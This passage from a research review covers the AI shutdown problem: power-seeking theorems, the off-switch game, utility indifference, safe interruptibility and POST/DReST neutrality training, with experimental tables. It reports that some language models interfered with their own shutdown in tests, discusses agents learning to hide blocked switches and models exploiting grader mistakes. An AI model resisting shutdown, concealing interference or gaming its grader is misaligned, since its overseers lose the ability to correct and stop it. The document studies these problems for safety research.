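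|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the dangerous hypothesis is true, only about one agent in 200 would survive 50 steps, but each survivor would still be almost certain that it was safe. Only the agent's death could correct this mistake, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

AIXI's confidence that it will survive applies only to the actions it takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is perfectly safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so its experience fits both the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that it isn't. It can therefore become certain that it will live for ever while still expecting a jump to kill it.

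In ordinary training, an agent can learn from its own terminations, because the program restarts the environment after each one and the agent keeps what it has learned. A robot that has been shut down a thousand times in simulation can estimate how likely the next shutdown is.

### Death or ignorance?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should count as death. A program that stops producing output may simply not predict anything about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that such gaps tend to coincide with a real risk of dying.

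Their alternative treats the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next and calculates the return under the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is 0 for ever, which gives the same values as death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 for ever. The fatal action in the example above would then be worth −10 instead of 0, and the agent would avoid it both before and after the shift.

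One of their examples shows how termination acts as a hidden cost. At each step, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns 1 and a risky one that earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything first. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

Always choosing the risky one is worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

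Without the danger, the risky action would be worth 2, so the chance of termination costs the agent 4/3 although no reward is negative.

Reading the gap in the agent's predictions as ignorance reverses the choice. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so the worst continuation after a gap is a reward of 1 forever. The risky policy is then worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, more than the safe policy's 1. An agent's response to a possible ending can therefore depend on a technical decision about how to fill a gap in its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and note that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

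### Survival as a means to other goals

Another argument for self-preservation applies whatever the sign of the rewards. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument to Omohundro.

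The two arguments can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a second robot will deliver the coffee if the first one shuts down. A robot whose goal is to get the coffee delivered has no reason to resist shutdown, but a robot that maximises its own reward would still lose the +10, because it has to be running to receive it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument about goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and the agent keeps receiving that state's reward. If an agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future and can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, it will settle in the state with the highest reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better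 to avoid shutdown. Adding 100 to every reward, or subtracting 100, doesn't change the agent's choice, because shutdown's reward changes by the same amount as the others.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards to the states, at least as many make it best to end up somewhere other than shutdown as make shutdown best. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost stays in one "game over" state for ever, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

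The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which trained agents rarely do.
- Every reassignment of the rewards counts equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random.
- The broad result about shutdown applies to an agent that maximises average reward and so ignores any temporary gain or loss. With discounting, the proofs need a stricter match between the options that two actions leave open.

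Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) aims to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

### How much does the counting show?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks we can learn little about real agents from the theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each one it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland had 97 states in the example above, it would contain 97 of the 100 places where the agent could settle, so by the same counting, most reward functions would favour going there.

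Anyone who accepts this conclusion has also found an easy way to make agents harmless. Those who reject it will probably say that the 97 states are so alike that a sensible agent would treat them as one. But then we can no longer predict what an agent will do by counting the states on each side, and the argument about shutdown relied on that count. I find this reasoning persuasive, since how many states a model contains depends partly on how its author divides up the world.

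Thorstad also objects that an agent maximises the rewards it has, not their reassigned versions. If its rewards favour shutdown, it will shut down even if most of the reassigned versions favour something else. The theorems are therefore relevant to agents whose rewards we don't know. When we know the rewards, we can check whether the agent would lose reward by shutting down. An agent with positive rewards for useful work usually would, because it can do the work only while it is running.

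Even if an agent would lose something by being shut down, it won't necessarily take drastic steps to prevent it. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the earlier condition, such values would raise k, which is how much the agent loses by preventing the shutdown. If an agent loses nothing it values by harming people, k may be low.

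### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when an agent would have an incentive to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot aims only to maximise U, so it places no separate value on staying on.

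Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows the true value and chooses correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next-best option because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting and acting would be equally valuable.

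The result holds only if the person's decision carries information about U. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is in a similar position because it takes its reward function as given, so it doesn't treat the press as evidence that its plan was a mistake.

People make mistakes, and this is the main objection to relying on the game. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

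0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the person's error rate has to be below 5%. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot leaves its switch alone only if the person is wrong less often than its own best guess would be. As a robot learns more about what people want, it has less reason to defer to them.

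Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

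In some cases the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that wrongly judged an adult to be no more competent than a toddler would disable the switch for the same reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise stresses that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a person of limited rationality will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

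Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its reason to wait but also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assume the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

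### Does reward become a language model's goal?

The arguments so far concern agents that compare outcomes by expected reward or by how well those outcomes serve a goal, and language models may not work this way. In the mathematics training described earlier, an episode is one answer, which normally ends when the model finishes writing. Nobody threatens to shut the model down, so it gets no practice at preventing a shutdown. The nearest equivalent is a length limit. If the program marks unfinished answers as wrong, a model that reaches the limit misses the reward, but it can only learn to finish sooner because it can't change the limit. After training, the model usually receives no rewards, so a shutdown takes none away.

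Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that we shouldn't expect training to produce an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. In policy-gradient training, a reward makes the tokens that came before it more likely. This can shape a model's behaviour without giving the model any desire for reward, or even a representation of it. The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. For example, if an agent was trained to eat pizza with rewards, we could test it by letting it choose between pizza with no reward and the reward with no pizza.

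Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and completing the task isn't always the best way to earn it. Suppose the program that grades a model marks 5% of answers wrongly. A model that always solves the problem scores 95%, while one that predicts the program's mistakes could score 100%. If a model ever tries predicting the mistakes, training will strengthen that approach.

It is harder to say whether a model will try to pursue reward itself. Early in training, completing the task and earning the reward may nearly always coincide, so the model could learn to pursue either. A robot that starts with no knowledge can hardly aim at reward before it has the concept. But a language model has already read about rewards and how AI systems might pursue them, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

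Turner later added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE. The argument is much weaker for AIXI, which explicitly searches for the actions with the highest expected reward. Another essay, *two notions of a goal*, distinguishes between learning from feedback and choosing actions. People do both at once, but an agent whose training has ended, such as a language model with fixed weights, only chooses actions. Such a model's past rewards explain how it came to behave as it does, but they don't establish what it is now trying to achieve.

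Even if reward never becomes a goal, training can still teach an agent to resist shutdown. If the agent could prevent shutdown in some training episodes, and doing so led to more reward, training would strengthen whatever behavior prevented it. Whether reward becomes a goal matters more in situations that training didn't cover. An agent that pursued reward would resist if it expected more reward from staying on. An agent whose goal was its task would resist if shutdown would leave the task unfinished. An agent that had only habits would do whatever had worked in similar situations.

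### Why might language models interfere with shutdown?

In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with their own shutdown. This could result from a learned drive to finish tasks. When models train on long problems, they often have to get past obstacles, such as a crashed program or a missing file, and they are rewarded only if they finish. A model could learn to treat shutdown as another obstacle. It would then resist shutdown much as an agent that wanted to survive would, but only while it had work left.

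Ambiguous instructions could also explain why a model interferes with its shutdown. If a person asks a model to complete a list of tasks and mentions that a shutdown may come, the model may interfere because it infers that the person cares more about finishing the tasks. This explanation is weaker if the model still interferes after a clear instruction to let the shutdown happen, unless training has taught it to prioritize some instructions over others.

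A third possibility is that the model resists shutdown by imitating stories. Language models learn to write by predicting text, including many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. When a test resembles such a story, the model may continue it by resisting shutdown. This would matter in practice even if it were only imitation, because a model that can run commands could disable a real off switch.

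These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test.

| Explanation | When interference should become rarer |
|---|---|
| Drive to finish tasks | The model has already completed its work |
| Ambiguous instructions | The instructions clearly put shutdown first |
| Imitation of text | The situation looks less like a story about AI |
| Pursuit of future reward | The model expects little reward from staying on |

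More than one explanation may be true of the same model, and a single change can affect several of them. For example, finishing the task removes both the unfinished work and any reward the model expected for completing it. If a model still interfered with its shutdown when it had no work left and had been clearly told to allow it, an unfinished task and a misunderstanding would both be poor explanations. The model could still be imitating, or pursuing a goal that requires it to stay on.

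## Can an agent be trained to be indifferent to shutdown?

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an agent neither prevent its own shutdown nor bring it about. They have tested some of these, mostly in small simulated worlds or with written choices. The two most obvious approaches, penalizing the agent for resisting shutdown and rewarding it for being shut down, have simple flaws.

Suppose a robot expects a return of 10 from the rest of its work and 0 after a shutdown, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off. The robot can leave the switch alone, block it or press it. Blocking or pressing the switch reduces its return by 1. The owner notices a blocked switch one time in ten.

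| What earns reward | Leave the switch alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work only | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| Work, with a penalty of 20 if the owner notices blocking | 5 | 7 | −1 |
| Work, with a reward of 15 for being shut down | 12.5 | 9 | 14 |

The penalty is too small to stop the robot from blocking the switch. A penalty above 40 would be enough, but only until the robot found a method that the owner notices less often. If the owner noticed one time in 100, the penalty would have to exceed 400. Training also gives the full reward for blocking that nobody notices, so the robot learns to hide it.

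The reward for being shut down makes pressing the switch the best option. A reward between 8 and 12 would work, because leaving the switch alone would then be better than either kind of interference. But that range falls as the robot works. Once the remaining work is worth 5, the range is 3 to 7, and a fixed reward of 10 gives the robot a reason to press the switch.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the reward for shutdown to match what the agent would otherwise have expected. Nate Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015 using two utility functions, which score a whole course of events much as a return does. U_N scores the agent's normal work and U_S scores how well it shuts down. The agent maximises

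U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press] if somebody does

Here E[U_N | no press] is the score the agent expects from its work if nobody presses the button, and E[U_S | press] is the score it expects for shutting down if somebody does. After a press, both are fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by shutting down well. Before a press, if the probability of one is p, the agent expects

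(1 − p) E[U_N | no press] + p E[U_N | no press] = E[U_N | no press]

The probability p has disappeared, so the agent gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely.

*Human Control* (2023) points out that, for the same reason, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Armstrong's result that such an agent is, in a certain sense, equivalent to one that ignores the possibility of shutdown. However, the indifferent agent doesn't need to believe that shutdown is impossible. An agent that did believe this might discover its mistake or draw other false conclusions from it.

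An agent that plans this way has no reason to keep its button working. If maintaining the wiring reduces its reward by 0.1 and brings no benefit when nobody presses the button, the agent will let the wiring fail. Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to repair broken safety measures and to remain correctable as they change, but indifference doesn't make agents do either.

The formula can also make the agent prefer a reckless plan. Suppose a safe plan always scores 10. A risky plan scores 20 half the time, and the other half it goes badly wrong and people press the button. The risky plan scores 20 if nobody presses the button, and the agent receives the same 20 in compensation if somebody does. The agent therefore chooses the risky plan and leaves people to stop the disasters. It would also gain by making sure that people press the button whenever things go badly.

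How well compensation works depends largely on when the program calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the compensation equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached the state where people can press the button. An agent can still gain by never reaching that state, for instance if it can put the button's parts to a slightly better use. It may also build other agents that have no button. The paper suggests setting the compensation to the reward the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

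A related idea is to treat a stop as truncation, the remedy described earlier for the robot that learned to avoid human interventions. This requires an accurate value estimate, because an agent that overestimates or underestimates its future reward will still gain or lose by being stopped.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies interruptions after which the agent continues learning. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside or 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the owner never meant the interruptions to be part of the task.

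"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy that forces it to take certain actions. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it learns this depends on the learning rule.

Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but its update uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two methods in a task with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second for a reward of 1. In the second, it can earn another 1, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

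Suppose the agent has learned these values. In the second state, the good action is then worth 2 and the forced one 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent moves there, receives 1 and is interrupted. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for moving becomes

Q-learning: 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2) = 2

Sarsa: 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 1 − 2) = 1.95

Q-learning leaves the forced action out of its update because a better one was available. Sarsa includes it, so its estimate of the value of moving keeps falling with further interruptions. If interruptions happen at least half the time, that estimate falls below 1.75, and the agent learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe-Sarsa, which replaces the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. If the policy selects the good action, the estimate stays at 2.

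The guarantee for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't always succeed during training. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, pressing the button interrupts the agent with probability 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited that state. The button fails one time in 10 after 100 visits and one time in 100 after 10,000.

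The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent shutdown breaks this assumption, so the proof covers only temporary interruptions. If the program recorded the interruption above as a termination, even Q-learning would lower its estimate, to 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 2) = 1.9.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised agent able to learn any deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, so even a very capable agent need not resist interruption. But they left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the policy directly. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, argue that it doesn't. They cite a 2017 test by Jan Leike and colleagues in a small grid world, where Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, allowed interruptions but A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned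 to resist them. This is a serious limitation for language models, because developers commonly train them with policy gradients.

Training for indifference has other gaps. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that an agent that ignores future interruptions won't save its work before a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. With several agents, each can also learn from interruptions of the others, so *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) proposes a different definition of safe interruptibility. And an agent that was never rewarded for avoiding shutdown in training might still avoid it in a new situation.

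### Agents that seek shutdown

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent the goal of being shut down. The agent does useful work to reach that goal, because people control the switch and press it once the work is done. If the agent becomes able to override them, it switches itself off, so a loss of human control leads to shutdown rather than a struggle over the switch. Martin and colleagues' earlier suggestion about negative rewards had a similar aim.

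The main objection to rewarding shutdown is that useful work may not be the quickest way to get switched off. Suppose shutdown brings a reward of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent is switched off after finishing a task in ten steps, the reward is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5. If it alarms people enough that they switch it off after two steps, the reward is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. People could remove this incentive by refusing to switch off an agent that misbehaves, but then they would have to leave a dangerous agent running.

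Thornley and colleagues add that such an agent might try to make sure nobody can ever turn it back on, and do serious harm in the process. Thorstad is less worried about agents that cause their own shutdown. His *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves such agents out of its definition of the problem because an agent about to cause a catastrophe arguably should encourage people to stop it.

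### No preference between different lengths

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent satisfying six assumptions about its preferences and planning will reliably block its shutdown button if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what would happen after a press. He proposes avoiding both results by training the agent to have no preference either way.

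Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown. Under POST, the agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

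Lacking a preference in this sense differs from valuing both options equally. If an agent equally valued a short trajectory with 3 coins and a long one with 5, adding a sixth coin to the long one would make the agent choose it every time, whereas a POST agent would still choose at random. No single utility function can describe a POST agent, so theorems that assume an agent can rank every pair of options don't apply to it.

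In the real world, an agent rarely chooses exactly when it will be shut down. It can only change the probabilities. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply neutrality, which means that the agent never pays a cost to shift probability from one length to another. Suppose an agent is writing a legal summary and has a choice:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
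|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shutdown time alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend effort on delaying shutdown | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score would delay shutdown. A neutral agent compares the scores for each shutdown time separately. For both times, it scores higher by not interfering (3 rather than 1, and 9 rather than 7), so it leaves the shutdown time alone.

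Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose at random between trajectory lengths is unlikely to resist shutdown at random too, because resisting nearly always uses some time or resources. An agent that freely leaves its trajectory length to chance, then spends resources to change the odds, would be like someone who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour from capable agents, but admit that the argument is somewhat speculative.

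### Training the agent to vary its choice

To train for POST, Thornley and colleagues make the agent play through the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of that length, and λ is between 0 and 1. This reward is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

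Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths and this is the fifth round, so (i − 1)/k = 2. If the agent chose the long trajectory in three of the first four rounds, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9³⁻² = 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 0.9¹⁻² ≈ 1.11. An agent that chose the same length 64 times in a row would get less than 4% of the basic reward in the 64th round. The agent can't alternate deliberately, because it doesn't know what it chose before. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove this in general.

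Dividing by m gives both lengths the same maximum, but a designer often won't know m exactly. Thornley and colleagues left out this correction and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 times the other's. The agents' entropy over lengths stayed above 0.5 when this ratio was between 0.1 and 10. This is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time has an entropy of 0.5.

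Thornley and colleagues' main example is a grid in which an episode lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agent can collect a coin worth at most 2 in a short episode, but can reach one worth 3 in a long episode. They used REINFORCE to train ten agents with DReST and ten with ordinary rewards, each for 131,072 rounds. They measured neutrality as the entropy over episode lengths, which is 1 for an even split, and usefulness as the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length it chose.

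| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The agents became useful about equally quickly under either reward. But a DReST agent that takes the short episode half the time collects about 2.5 per episode, while one that always extends the episode collects 3. The usefulness measure excludes this loss of about 0.5 per episode by design.

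*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. On the test grids, ordinary agents had a neutrality of 0, while DReST agents reached 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. DReST agents also scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 (PPO) and 0.64 (A2C) for ordinary agents. Ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, so the DReST agents' random choices may have kept them from memorising those grids.

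### Results with language models

An early experiment with a small language model looked very successful, but the researchers later found that the order of the options partly drove some of the results. An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* repeated the experiment with four larger models and randomised the order. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task and asked the model to choose when it would be shut down and how well it would do the task.

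On new tasks of this kind, neutrality rose to between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that chose perfectly evenly would score about 0.90 with the number of answers sampled. The models still nearly always chose the better work for the time they had.

A harder test used 500 choices similar to the legal summary above, none of which appeared in training. In a second set of 300, delaying shutdown raised the expected score by less. The table shows how often each model gave something up to delay shutdown.

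| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST affected every model, but none came close to neutrality. Granite, which did best on the main test, still gave something up to delay shutdown in two-thirds of its answers. The researchers added the second test after noticing that DReST worked best when the gain was small, so the larger effects on that test need confirming on new prompts.

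The change doesn't seem to come from models answering at random. Random answers would move the rates towards 50%, but Qwen's rate on the second test fell below that. DReST models also still influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the score for one shutdown time without lowering it for the other. They influenced it in only 3% to 8% of answers when doing so lowered the expected score and the score for each shutdown time.

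### Is the cost worth paying?

Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. An agent trained with DReST presses a button only half the time, even when pressing it would give the agent time to collect a million more coins. In deployment, a neutral robot might not spend a minute recharging its battery to gain hours of useful work, because it would get less done by any given shutdown time if it recharged.

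Thornley replies that a neutral agent can still be useful, because it behaves roughly like someone who is certain that he can't affect when he will die. Such a person still has reason to work well and finish important tasks early. Thornley and colleagues haven't yet tested this in realistic work, and a neutral agent would still do worse at tasks where it's worth using resources to stay on.

Thorstad also doubts that training for neutrality is necessary. He compares an agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that would rather stay on may likewise shut down when asked, either because it respects the request or because it takes it as a sign of danger, as in the off-switch game. Thornley's theorem doesn't include such requests.

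Experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, as Thorstad describes them, partly support this view. Schlatter's team gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared in three models when they were told exactly how to comply.

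Clear instructions are therefore an easy first remedy. But Thornley's proposal is meant as a safeguard in case agents learn the wrong goals, and such agents might not care about instructions. Thorstad replies that advocates still have to show that agents are likely to be so indifferent to people's wishes.

A safeguard against bad goals is of little use if it is as hard to train as good goals. Thornley thinks neutrality should be easier to train, because a program can measure a trajectory's length exactly and the rule is simple. He and his colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other trained traits carry over to new situations.

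Other agents could provide a way around the safeguard, because POST doesn't stop an agent from creating helpers that are useful regardless of when it is shut down itself. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replies that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing. This makes the helpers easier to notice but doesn't guarantee that people can stop them.

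### What each proposal requires

| Proposal | What training must achieve | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent maximises a utility with accurate compensation for shutdown | Mainly mathematical analysis |
| Safe interruptibility | The learning rule ignores forced actions | Proofs and a small grid world |
| Shutdown-seeking | The agent reliably acquires the goal of being shut down, and work is its best route there | Mainly philosophical argument |
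| No preference between lengths | Random choice of length in training becomes neutrality in use | Grid worlds and written choices by four language models |

Cullen and colleagues name one other proposal with experimental support, by Rubi Hudson. It changes the training environment so that an agent behaves as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes.

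Safe interruptibility requires the least of the agent's goals, but it doesn't suit the usual training methods for language models. Thornley's proposal is compatible with those methods and has more experimental support than the others. In those experiments, however, a model only stated a choice about a hypothetical shutdown, without having been asked to stop.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) uses a more realistic test. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent working on a task, such as programming, and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to halt. Its first evaluation covered seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Running the same test on models trained with DReST would show whether neutrality in written choices makes an agent more likely to stop in the middle of a task.
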